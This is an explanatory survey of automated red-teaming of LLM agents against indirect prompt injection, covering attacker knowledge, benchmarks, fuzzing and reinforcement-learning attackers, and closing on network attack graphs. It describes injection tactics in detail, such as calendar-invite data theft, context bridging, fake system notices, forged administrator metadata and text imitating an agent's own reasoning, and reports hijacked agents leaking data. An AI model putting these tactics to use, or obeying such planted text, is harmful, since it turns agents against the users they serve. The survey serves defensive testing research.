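# Encoding attacker domain knowledge into automated testing of LLM agents

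## What does it mean to give an automated tester an attacker's knowledge?

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, and runs it in a loop until it has finished a user's task. LLM agents now answer mail and edit code, which involves reading a lot of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An LLM has no formal way of telling instructions from data, since both arrive as one stream of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in an email, a web page or other content the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker with the user's permissions. The user is normally the victim, unlike in direct prompt injection, where the attacker types to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a model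 inside an email client that forwards certain messages to an attacker's inbox.

Organisations look for such weaknesses by attacking their own systems first. In conventional computer security this is called penetration testing. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". For AI systems the usual term is red teaming, which NIST defines as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour.

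The NCSC assumes in its definition that the tester knows what an adversary knows. A human penetration tester more or less does. An automated tester has only the knowledge that people build into it and what it picks up by trial and error, and how much they should build in is an open question.

In such a tester, one program, the attacker, writes the injected text. The agent under test, called the target, then runs on that text, and a judge (another LLM or a few lines of code) decides whether the attack worked. The attacker often has only black-box access, so it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights or activations. Researchers define black-box access differently. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker grey-box if it sees the target's intermediate steps, and black-box if it sees only the final output and whether the attack succeeded.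 *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) calls its attacker black-box, although that attacker reads the whole transcript of tool calls.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), but its denominator varies between papers and should be checked before two rates are compared. Damianakis and Psounis count scenarios, and they treat a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds within the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets per scenario. A larger budget can therefore raise the rate but never lower it. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead divides successes by executed tests. The two measures can differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which human attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but broke 13 of 37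 scenarios.

### An assistant and a calendar entry

For example, an office assistant might be able to read its user's mail and calendar and send mail. An attacker controls the text of one calendar entry, since anybody can send an invitation, and wants the assistant to send private data from the mailbox to an outside address. The user asks the assistant to go through the week's meetings and deal with any follow-ups. For the attack to work, the assistant has to open the entry, treat its text as a request, find the data and send it, without any safeguard stopping it.

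In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants in much this way, using their own accounts. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios through invitations, emails and shared documents, including the theft of a user's emails. Ordinary requests, such as a question about upcoming meetings, triggered the attacks. Google responded with confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

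### Five kinds of attacker knowledge

"Knowledge" covers rather different things in this literature, and it helps to pull them apart on the one example.

The simplest kind of attacker knowledge is *facts about the target*, such as which tools the assistant has, whether it asks the user before sending mail, what the user is called, and which model it runs on. ASPIRE, a red-teaming system from Google, starts with a reconnaissance stage that collects such facts from the agent's description and tool specifications before it runs any tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much names matter in attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A message that addressed nobody by name succeeded in 45.8% of scenarios. Using the correct names for both user and model raised this only slightly, to 47.7%, but a wrong user name roughly halved it to 23.2%, and a wrong model name to 23.7%. Names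 are among the easiest facts to obtain, though, and whether the assistant asks before sending mail probably matters much more.

An *action model* lists an attacker's possible moves, with the conditions and effects of each. In the example, "the assistant reads the calendar" requires a user request that involves the calendar, and it puts the attacker's text into the model's context. "The assistant sends mail" requires that text in context, a working send tool and no confirmation step. Because the effect of one move meets a condition of the next, a program can chain the moves into a plan or combine the possible chains in an attack graph.

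ASPIRE keeps something similar, which He and colleagues call an Agent Security Behavior Graph. Its links represent possible flows of information from the places where outsiders can leave text, through the agent's planning, to its actions. Each link also records the evidence gathered so far. In their example, which is close to the one above, a path runs from a calendar injection to the email tool. Retrieval works in all four tests, and the injected request gets as far as sending mail in two. A confirmation guard blocks one branch, and another branch, into the agent's long-term memory, is still untested. Unlike an ordinary action model, which is complete before testing starts, this graph begins as a set of guesses that the tests correct.

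A *technique taxonomy* is about the wording of the planted text, and it leaves the route alone. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, a catalogue that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs them and deliberately sets aside how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how anyone found the wording. Its six classes correspond to six things an attacker can alter while the request stays the same:

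- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to inspection
- the reason given for complying
- the situation in which the request seems to arise
- the form of the response

The version of the taxonomy that AUTOPI uses has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques below the classes. The attacker in the example could format the calendar text to look like a system notice, which changes its apparent source, or appeal to urgency and authority, which gives the agent a reason to comply. Both attacks would take the same route through the calendar and target the same data.

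*Strategies learned from experience* come from earlier test runs. PIMiner, a system built by Wang and colleagues, writes them into a library with one text file per strategy. Each file records which target models and kinds of task the strategy suits, a general template, some worked examples and the conditions under which it is known to fail. For the office assistant, an entry might record that a request disguised as an outstanding follow-up tends to succeed when the user has asked about follow-ups, and fails where the assistant checks recipients. The memory in ASPIRE instead holds advice about running the search, such as when to give up on the calendar and try the mailbox, or when a route has stopped yielding anything new.

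The fifth kind of knowledge is *finished attack texts*, messages ready to paste into the calendar entry. A text that a search starts from and varies is called a seed. Finished texts are the most specific of the five kinds and the easiest to use. They also explain the least, because it is impossible to tell from the text alone which of its features made the attack succeed.

### From generic to knowledge-rich

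Hardly any tester is at either end of the scale. At the generic end, the attacker has no explicit model or catalogue and improves from feedback alone, whether by rewriting a failed message, mutating seeds (fuzzing) or training the attacking model on its own successes (reinforcement learning). But a search with no prior knowledge would be hopeless. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens, nearly all useless as attacks. Generic methods work because the candidates are written by an LLM that was trained on an enormous amount of human persuasion and presumably a fair amount about prompt injection. The LLM therefore already contains some attacker knowledge, in a form that nobody can inspect or edit.

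Reinforcement learning makes testers even harder to place on the scale. Wang and colleagues argue that trained attackers beat search methods because training accumulates knowledge across many cases, while a typical search starts from scratch on each one. If they are right, a trained attacker also has knowledge, stored in its model weights. PIMiner is designed to accumulate knowledge in writing instead, in a library that starts as a blank template. "Codified" therefore describes the form of the knowledge, which a program may have written. AUTOPI is another mixture, combining a published taxonomy, an optional seed and an LLM judge whose comments on failed attempts guide the rewriting.

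Three tests show whether the written part is useful. One is *coverage*, the share of some defined set for which at least one attack succeeded. A tester that breaks the office assistant every time with a fake system notice has a perfect ASR, but the assistant's developers still don't know whether an appeal to urgency would also work. The choice of set matters, and it varies: AUTOPI counts techniques, while ASPIRE counts things such as tools and environments. Scoring a tester against the catalogue that guided it may also bias the result. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this by labelling every attacker's successful texts after the run, from the text alone, and by adding a measure of diversity that uses no taxonomy.

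*Brittleness* is failure when the target differs, for example because it runs on another model or asks for confirmation before sending. *Staleness* is failure as time passes, for instance because developers have trained their models against a well-known wording. The two are hard to tell apart. AgentDojo's stock attack message succeeded in 47.7% of scenarios against GPT-4o in 2024. When Damianakis and Psounis tried it in 2026, it succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. These lower rates don't by themselves show staleness, because the model and the benchmark had also changed. Separating the two effects cleanly requires testing several targets at one date to measure brittleness, and successive versions of one product to measure staleness.

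### AgentDojo and IPI Arena

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. One of them, AgentDojo, simulates four working environments: an office workspace with mail, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Across these environments, an agent has 74 tools that read and change a stored state, so an email it sends ends up in a simulated outbox. Each scenario pairs a user task ("how many appointments do I have today?") with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Certain fields in the data are placeholders for the attacker's text, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that these sit inside realistic content such as the body of an email. The office assistant would fit into the workspace environment, where one of the injection tasks is to mail a security code to the attacker.

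Ordinary code checks whether an attack succeeded. It inspects the state of the environment after the run and, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the record of tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The original release pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 scenarios, 240 of them in the workspace. The version that Damianakis and Psounis use has 949, with 560 in the workspace. The other three environments total 389 scenarios in both versions, so the workspace's share of the benchmark grew from 38% to 59%. Damianakis and Psounis call the workspace the hardest of the four environments. Overall ASRs from 2024 and 2026 therefore average over different mixes of environments, and some of the fall in the stock message's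 success may come from the change in mix alone.

IPI Arena is the open release of the competition on Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve other models. The AI security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. There are 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario specifies a harmless user task, a place for the injection, a harmful action and criteria for success. Each test starts partway through a conversation, with the attacker's text in the latest piece of outside content. The agent then gets one turn, in which it may call several tools. The harmful action is closely related to the user's task. For example, an agent sorting mail might mark an important deadline notice as read, so that its user misses the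 deadline.

The standard for a successful attack is stricter than in AgentDojo. In most scenarios, a program checks that the agent took the harmful action, and an LLM then scores the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it hides the attack from the user. The reply must score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios use only the program, and two use only the LLM. The office assistant would have to send the private data and then summarize the week for the user without mentioning that it had sent anything. The published kit omits the attack texts, except for a separate set of 95 that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. When Damianakis and Psounis reused AgentDojo's stock message on the 41 scenarios, it succeeded in none of them.

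Both benchmarks give the attacker information that a real one would have to find out. In IPI Arena the attacker sees the conversation so far and knows the exact action to aim for, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge is more permissive than real conditions. AgentDojo puts the injected text where the user's task will lead the agent to read it. The benchmarks therefore supply most of the facts about the target and much of the route, which would otherwise come from reconnaissance and an action model, so a test on these fixed scenarios mainly compares taxonomies, learned strategies and finished texts. He and colleagues avoid this by using only the environments from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, and letting ASPIRE choose the consequence, the place of injection and the user's request. As a result, ASPIRE's ASR no longer refers to a fixed list of scenarios and can't be compared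 with an ordinary AgentDojo score.

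## How does generic search attack an agent?

Generic search needs a supply of new attack texts and feedback for choosing which to develop. Language models write new texts easily, but feedback is scarcer because an attack on an agent mostly either works or doesn't. Chen, Zhang and Tramer (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, contrast this with jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to get a model to produce forbidden content. A search for jailbreaks can push the model towards compliance in general, whereas an injection has to cause one particular tool call with the correct parameters. If the office assistant follows the instructions in the calendar entry but mails the data to a mistyped address, the attacker scores zero, just as if the assistant had ignored the entry.

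Three families of methods address this problem: iterative refinement, fuzzing and reinforcement learning. Much of the work on them goes into getting more information from each attempt than whether it succeeded.

### How far does repetition go?

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose that each injected message has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that *n* messages all fail is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% after 10 messages, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Under these assumptions, a target that resists 99% of messages offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

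Real attempts aren't independent. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and sent ten messages in each of 560 test cases from the AgentDyn benchmark. Of these messages, 18.3% succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the ten would have succeeded in about 87% of the test cases, but this happened in only 45.0%.

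Part of the gap probably comes from differences between test cases. If any given message succeeded 41% of the time in 45% of the test cases and never in the rest, both averages would almost exactly match those observed, and an eleventh message would hardly help. The messages also resemble each other because one attacker wrote them all, so a target that detects one fake system notice will probably detect the next. An attacker that can read its own failures may also write better messages over time, which would have the opposite effect.

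### Iterative refinement

PAIR and TAP, both built for jailbreaking in 2023, are the early examples of an attacker that learns from failure within a run. An attacker LLM writes a message, receives the target's response and uses it to rewrite the message. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) describes PAIR as a conversation over several rounds and TAP as a tree search. A conversation can use up its whole budget refining a poor first idea. A tree search tries several rewrites of the same message, so it can drop one branch and continue with another.

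PAIR and TAP both start afresh on each scenario, so running them over a large benchmark takes a lot of compute. They also transfer only partly to agents. Yin, Geng and colleagues tried them on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests a single decision by the agent. TAP succeeded in 40% of scenarios against GPT-4o-mini and PAIR in 24%, but against the newer GPT-5-nano these rates fell to 8% and 1%.

### Fuzzing

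Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tester feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to jailbreaks. Random changes to characters would turn an English text into nonsense, so *GPTFUZZER* used an LLM to make the changes. The LLM can write a new text in a similar style, merge two texts, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one.

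Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, kept these five mutations and applied the method to indirect prompt injection. AgentVigil starts from a corpus of attack templates with blanks for the user's task, the attacker's goal and the model's name. It tries the templates on a set of tasks to give each a first score, and then repeats a loop:

1. Choose a promising seed.
2. Have a small helper model (GPT-4o-mini) mutate it in one of the five ways.
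3. Run the target with the new text on a sample of tasks.
4. Score the new text and add it to the pool.

A text's score is the share of tasks in which it worked, plus a bonus for any task that no earlier text had broken. With the bonus, a text that rarely works can still rank highly if it breaks a task that none had broken before.

Choosing the seed involves a trade-off. A search that always picks the best text so far will miss others that had an unlucky start, while picking at random wastes most of the budget. GPTFuzzer's developers borrowed a standard compromise, the upper confidence bound, which ranks each seed by

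score = r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here *r* is the seed's average reward so far, *N* is the number of rounds the search has run, *n* is the number of times it has chosen this seed, and *c* is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus for seeds the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the pool for the office assistant holds two seeds after 20 rounds, and *c* is 0.5. The search has chosen a fake system notice 15 times, with an average reward of 0.50, and an appeal to urgency 5 times, with an average of 0.35. With their bonuses added, the notice scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 and the appeal scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85, so the search picks the appeal despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.35, the search picks the appeal in the next round too. After that, the appeal's bonus has shrunk enough that the notice scores higher, 0.81 to 0.79.

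AgentVigil uses nearly the same formula, but it replaces the average reward with the seed's own score and omits the factor of 2. It also adds a visit to every ancestor of each new text, so a well-explored family of texts gradually loses its bonus.

Wang, Siu and colleagues tested AgentVigil on 142 AgentDojo tasks, running ten rounds of three new texts each, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the target. AgentDojo's own handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of tasks. AgentVigil's starting corpus reached 63% before any fuzzing, and fuzzing raised this to 71%. Most of the improvement came from better starting texts, which the researchers had collected from earlier papers, online sources and human experience. Some of the corpus's lead may reflect its size, if a task counted as broken once any of the texts worked. Fuzzing accounted for a larger share of the improvement on a second benchmark, of web-browsing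 agents, where the corpus raised the success rate from 36% to 54% and fuzzing raised it to 70%. When the researchers replaced the corpus with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, progress stopped after about four rounds.

#### Tool calls as feedback

AgentVigil's only feedback is whether an attack worked. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added a finer signal, the sequence of tools the agent calls. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it runs code that no earlier input reached. Code coverage reveals little about an agent's behavior because the same few lines run whatever the model decides, but the tools it calls and their order reflect its decisions.

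VeriGrey logs every tool call. If a failed message produces a sequence of calls that isn't yet in the log, VeriGrey keeps the message as a seed. It also gives each seed an "energy", which is the number of mutated versions to make from it. The energy rises by one each for a new tool, a new step from one tool to another, and a new overall sequence. In the office example, VeriGrey would keep a message that got the assistant to search the mailbox for the first time, even though the assistant sent nothing. The tester needs access to the tool calls for this, which a developer has and an outsider usually doesn't.

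On AgentDojo, each VeriGrey campaign takes one user task and tries to reach all the attacker's goals in the task's environment (8.7 on average) within 100 runs of the agent. With GPT-4.1 as the target, VeriGrey reached 70.7% of the goals at least once. Without the tool-call feedback, the rate fell to 59.6%. The feedback mattered most for the hard goals, which often need many steps. Removing it cut the rate on those goals from 43.3% to 21.6%.

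Context bridging made a larger difference. This is Zhang and colleagues' term for making the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's own task. The prompt for mutating messages instructs the LLM to do this, and without that instruction VeriGrey reached only 44.0% of the goals and 13.4% of the hard ones. VeriGrey uses a generic fuzzing algorithm, but its most valuable component is the attacker expertise in a sentence or two of that prompt.

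Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills". They took ten malicious skills from its public registry, and the assistant followed the malicious instructions in only one of the originals. Given up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey produced working versions of all ten with the model Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

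### Reinforcement learning

Refinement and fuzzing improve the attack messages, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model that writes them. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the model can write a message for a new scenario without another search.

The methods here build on an algorithm called GRPO. For each scenario, the attacker writes a group of messages, and each message earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. GRPO then calculates each message's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the message's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how much more or less likely training makes such a message. If one message in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of about +2.6 and the seven failures have about −0.4 each. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing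 from the group.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presented RL-Hammer, an early method of this kind. Facebook Research, which released the code, says it trains from scratch, without warm-up data. To avoid groups in which every attempt fails, RL-Hammer trains against two targets at once, a weak one without defences and the defended one under test. *Learning to Inject* (Chen and colleagues) instead uses a learned reward that compares candidate texts, so that one failure can rank above another.

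PISmith deals with two further problems. The first is that a few early successes against a strong defence can dominate training. The attacker copies their wording, so its messages become alike and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works broadly. Yin, Geng and colleagues measure this as a collapse in entropy, the randomness of the attacker's word choice. PISmith therefore adds a reward for randomness when entropy falls below a threshold, and makes this reward larger while successes are rare. The second problem is that the many failures can outweigh the rare successes in training, so PISmith multiplies the advantage of those successes, for instance by up to five.

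PISmith tested both remedies against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, on 13 sets of tasks such as question answering and summarising, none of which involved an agent. Plain GRPO succeeded with 5% of messages. The success rate rose to 9% with only the extra weight for successes, 57% with only the randomness, and 87% with both. PISmith's attacker had trained on 100 examples from one of the 13 sets.

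#### When every attempt fails

Neither remedy helps if there are no successes, which Yin, Jin and colleagues call the cold-start problem. If each message succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* messages contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. For groups of eight, that is 7.7% when *s* is 1%, but only about 0.08% when *s* is one in ten thousand. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to attack GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra directly, neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer produced any working attacks.

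Their solution is a curriculum of increasingly robust targets. They trained the attacker with PISmith first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, and finally Terra, carrying the weights over each time. Before each stage, they checked that the current attacker occasionally succeeded against the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed this check, with no success against Terra in 1,800 attempts. After training against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which is too low for a useful attack but enough for RL to learn from. After training against Terra, it succeeded in the 45.0% of test cases mentioned above. Without the Luna stage, the final figure was 1.6%.

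Starting with an easy target can produce a weaker attacker. When training began with GPT-4o-mini, the easier target, the attacker later broke Luna in 1.4% of test cases, compared with 87.5% when training began with GPT-5-nano.

The messages suggest why. Yin, Jin and colleagues compared what each attacker wrote for the same scenario. The one trained on GPT-4o-mini cancelled the user's task in capital letters and demanded the attacker's goal instead, an open contradiction that a robust model has learned to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task, claimed the attacker's goal now had to come first, and threatened a system failure otherwise. Later attackers dropped most of the threats and calmly presented the goal as the first step of an updated task.

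This is much the same idea as context bridging, which Zhang and colleagues had written into VeriGrey's instructions. The Qwen attacker's prompt didn't suggest it. The prompt recommended sounding authoritative and urgent, which the attacker largely stopped doing after training against stronger targets. It is hard to know how much Qwen had absorbed about such tactics before RL began, but the reward was evidently enough to bring this one out. RL also needed a suitable sequence of targets to find the tactic, which is more work than writing it into a prompt.

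### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied RL to the problem on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking agent that started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and was trained with about as much compute as the RL stage of a recent production model. The paper calls this training run the largest documented one for LLM safety. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

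#### What the attacker may see and change

For indirect injection, GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, such as one search result or a downloaded report. It can't edit files that carry the user's standing instructions or change how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content where its text will go. Automated checks reject attacks that break these rules or exceed limits on format and length, since RL would otherwise reward the attacker for editing things that no real outsider controls.

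Wallace and colleagues describe the access as black-box, with a limited number of queries. However, GPT-Red sometimes receives the target's complete run, and often the probability that the target assigned to each word, which is more than black-box access usually provides. A failed attack can therefore still show whether the target came closer to taking the action the attacker wanted.

GPT-Red has a command-line terminal and a tool for querying the target. It writes an attack to a file and passes the file to the tool. The tool inserts the attack at the agreed place, runs the target and returns the run, often with probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates and tests many variants.

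Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of access helps by giving an untrained attacker the same number of queries under two conditions. In one it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The attacker succeeded in more cases when it saw the results, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The task was to make a model break its developer's instructions, which isn't indirect injection, but the result is direct evidence that learning between attempts can work better than making independent ones.

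#### Self-play

The attacker and several targets, which the paper calls defenders, train together. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where outside text could enter, usually a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal and the permitted information.
3. GPT-Red experiments with the querying tool and submits a final attack. The program discards the experiments.
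4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and gives no reward if it isn't.
5. It inserts the attack and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. It scores GPT-Red on reaching its goal and the defender on completing the user's task.
7. It updates the weights of both models.

In self-play, old attacks stop earning rewards as the defenders improve, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made crude attempts to override previous instructions. Later it began planting text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Outside researchers independently discovered this attack at about the same time.

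OpenAI made the training material by converting tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web research, reading mail and calendars, calling arbitrary functions and writing code. GPT-Red can also place its instructions inside images.

#### Comparison with human attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on the scenarios of the 2025 competition behind IPI Arena, which it had not trained on. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario, had a model write a new one, and ran it against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well on average as the human participants when prompted to write one attack without testing, and considerably better with the querying tool. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate, well ahead of the humans.

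This is strong evidence that a trained attacker can outperform typical competition entrants once somebody has fixed the goal and the injection point. Because the comparison is between averages, it is weaker evidence about the best human attackers. GPT-Red had probably trained against GPT-5.1, since its opponents included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

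GPT-Red did more of the work in two further tests. In the first, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. It used false metadata to make its message appear to come from an administrator. In the second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each worked through ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They were about equal on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

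### How generic are these methods?

People put a good deal of knowledge into all of these systems, most visibly in the seeds. GPTFuzzer began with 77 jailbreak templates that people had posted online, and the best of them worked for 99 of 100 test questions against the ChatGPT of the time, before any search. Seeds that fail on their own can still be useful. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2 even when they started from templates that had failed.

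The attacking model is another source, and its contribution varies greatly by model. Without RL, Qwen3-4B broke no test cases on five of the six additional models that Yin, Jin and colleagues tried, and 0.2% on the sixth. GPT-5.5, also without training as an attacker, matched the average human entrant in OpenAI's comparison. The two results aren't directly comparable because the targets differed, but a method that looks like pure search clearly starts with far more when the attacker is GPT-5.5 than when it is a small model.

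Training environments hold a different kind of knowledge. When OpenAI's researchers decide that an attacker may edit an email's body but not the mail tool itself, they specify where outsiders can reach an agent. Their lists of goals, such as stealing data or running untrusted code, record what an attacker would want. An action model would state these facts explicitly, while GPT-Red receives them one scenario at a time, without anyone having to connect them.

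Judges also have to contain someone's definition of a successful attack. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on 7,700 model responses they labelled by hand, using written definitions of partial and full compliance. In AgentDojo, the definition is in the code that checks each injection task. When a judge also gives feedback on failed attempts, as in GPT-Red's querying tool, its instructions can influence the direction of the search as well as the final score.

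### Why search settles on a few tricks

A search rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of attack. Suppose a fake system notice works on the office assistant 50% of the time and a false prerequisite works 40% of the time. An RL attacker that uses both earns more on average from the notice, so training makes it use the notice more often. Its average reward is highest when it uses only the notice. By then it has stopped testing the false prerequisite, even though the assistant would still fall for it 40% of the time.

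Early luck has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues warn that the upper confidence bound can keep favouring the descendants of a seed that happened to succeed first. To counter this, their variant sometimes returns to an older text and reduces the reward as a line of descent gets longer. PISmith's entropy collapse is the same problem in reinforcement learning.

RL-Hammer's stated aim encourages some narrowing. Facebook Research presents its techniques as a way to obtain "highly effective, universal attacks", and a universal attack needn't change much from task to task. In an example from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asks an agent to open a recipe page that contains a request to transfer money. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B ignored the original request, but after 20 passes of training, RL-Hammer produced a version that worked. It repeats the original request and adds that all authorisation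 is complete and no further questions are necessary, assurances that would fit almost any request.

When GPT-Red's developers at OpenAI ran self-play with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker alone against a fixed defender made it good against that defender, but worse against others and more repetitive. Using many defenders with different strengths helped. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor them to each defender. Wallace and colleagues report that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse even within a single scenario, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measurement.

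The remedies in these systems all reward a proxy for variety in technique. AgentVigil gives a bonus for newly broken tasks, but the same trick can break many tasks. VeriGrey rewards new sequences of tool calls, which reflect the agent's behaviour more than the attacker's method. PISmith rewards randomness in wording, so an attacker can earn the bonus by rephrasing one idea. Using a varied set of defenders comes closest to rewarding varied techniques, because a trick that fails against some of them forces the attacker to find another, but the variety it produces is limited by how the chosen defenders differ.

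## How did automated penetration testing write down what attackers know?

Generic search starts without a list of possible attacks. Researchers who automated network penetration testing had something close to one, because software flaws have names and published descriptions. Each flaw also usually gives an attacker something definite, such as control of one machine. It was harder to work out what an attacker could reach by using several flaws in turn. A scanner can report a flaw on a web server and another on a database, but whether an outsider can reach the database depends on how the machines connect.

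### Attack trees and the first attack graphs

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and breaks it down into smaller goals. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the idea in 1999. Some goals require only one of the branches below them, and others require all of them. An analyst assigns a cost to each leaf, and a program works upwards, taking the cheapest branch where one is enough and adding up the costs where all are required. Suppose an attacker can read a payroll database either by bribing an administrator, at a cost of 20, or by breaking into a workstation for 3 and stealing a login for 5. The second route costs 8 in total, so making administrators harder to bribe wouldn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack.

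People write these trees by hand. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, notes that this keeps the amount of computation low, but that a tree can't reveal attacks that combine steps in ways its author didn't foresee.

In 1998, Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed a program that combines individual steps into whole attacks. The program takes three inputs. Attack templates describe single steps in general terms, with the conditions each step needs. A configuration file describes the network being analyzed, and an attacker profile lists what the attacker starts with, such as skills, tools or physical access to a machine. The program starts from the attacker's goal, finds every template that could produce it, and looks for ways to meet those templates' conditions. The result is an attack graph, in which any path from a starting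 point to the goal is an attack, including paths that nobody wrote down as a whole.

Each step can have a probability of success. If the steps are independent, a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. Taking −log of each probability turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the attack most likely to succeed. A path with more steps can be the better one: three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 succeed together about 49% of the time, compared with 40% for two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Phillips and Swiler expected many of these probabilities to come from polling experts, so they recommended looking at all the near-shortest paths. Their paper describes a design, and they acknowledged that they hadn't yet built a graph of realistic size.

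### A network with three machines

Consider a network with a web server, a staff workstation and a database. Outsiders can connect to the web server, the web server can connect to the workstation, and the workstation can connect to the database. The web server and the workstation each run a program with a known flaw. The web server also stores a login for the workstation, and the workstation stores one for the database. The attacker starts outside and wants control of the database. Three kinds of action are enough to describe the possible attacks:

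| Action | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw on Y from X | Attacker controls X; X can connect to Y; Y has a flaw | Attacker controls Y |
| Collect a login for Y from X | Attacker controls X; X stores a login for Y | Attacker has a login for Y |
| Log in to Y from X | Attacker controls X; X can connect to Y; attacker has a login for Y | Attacker controls Y |

A program can derive the attack graph by repeatedly asking which actions are now possible:

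1. At the start, the attacker can only exploit the flaw on the web server, and gains control of it.
2. From there, the attacker can exploit the flaw on the workstation or collect the workstation's login.
3. The login opens a second way to control the workstation.
4. On the workstation, the attacker can collect the database login.
5. With that login, the attacker can log in to the database.

The graph contains six possible actions and five facts that the attacker can gain. The shortest plan has four actions: exploit the web server, exploit the workstation, collect the database login, and log in to the database. A plan that uses the stored workstation login has five. If an exploit takes ten minutes and every other action takes one, the four-action plan takes 22 minutes and the five-action plan takes 14, so a planner that minimises time would choose the five-action plan.

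The graph also helps defenders choose what to fix. Fixing the workstation's flaw blocks only the shorter plan. Deleting the database login from the workstation blocks both, though a list of software flaws wouldn't include that login.

### What if the attacker never loses anything?

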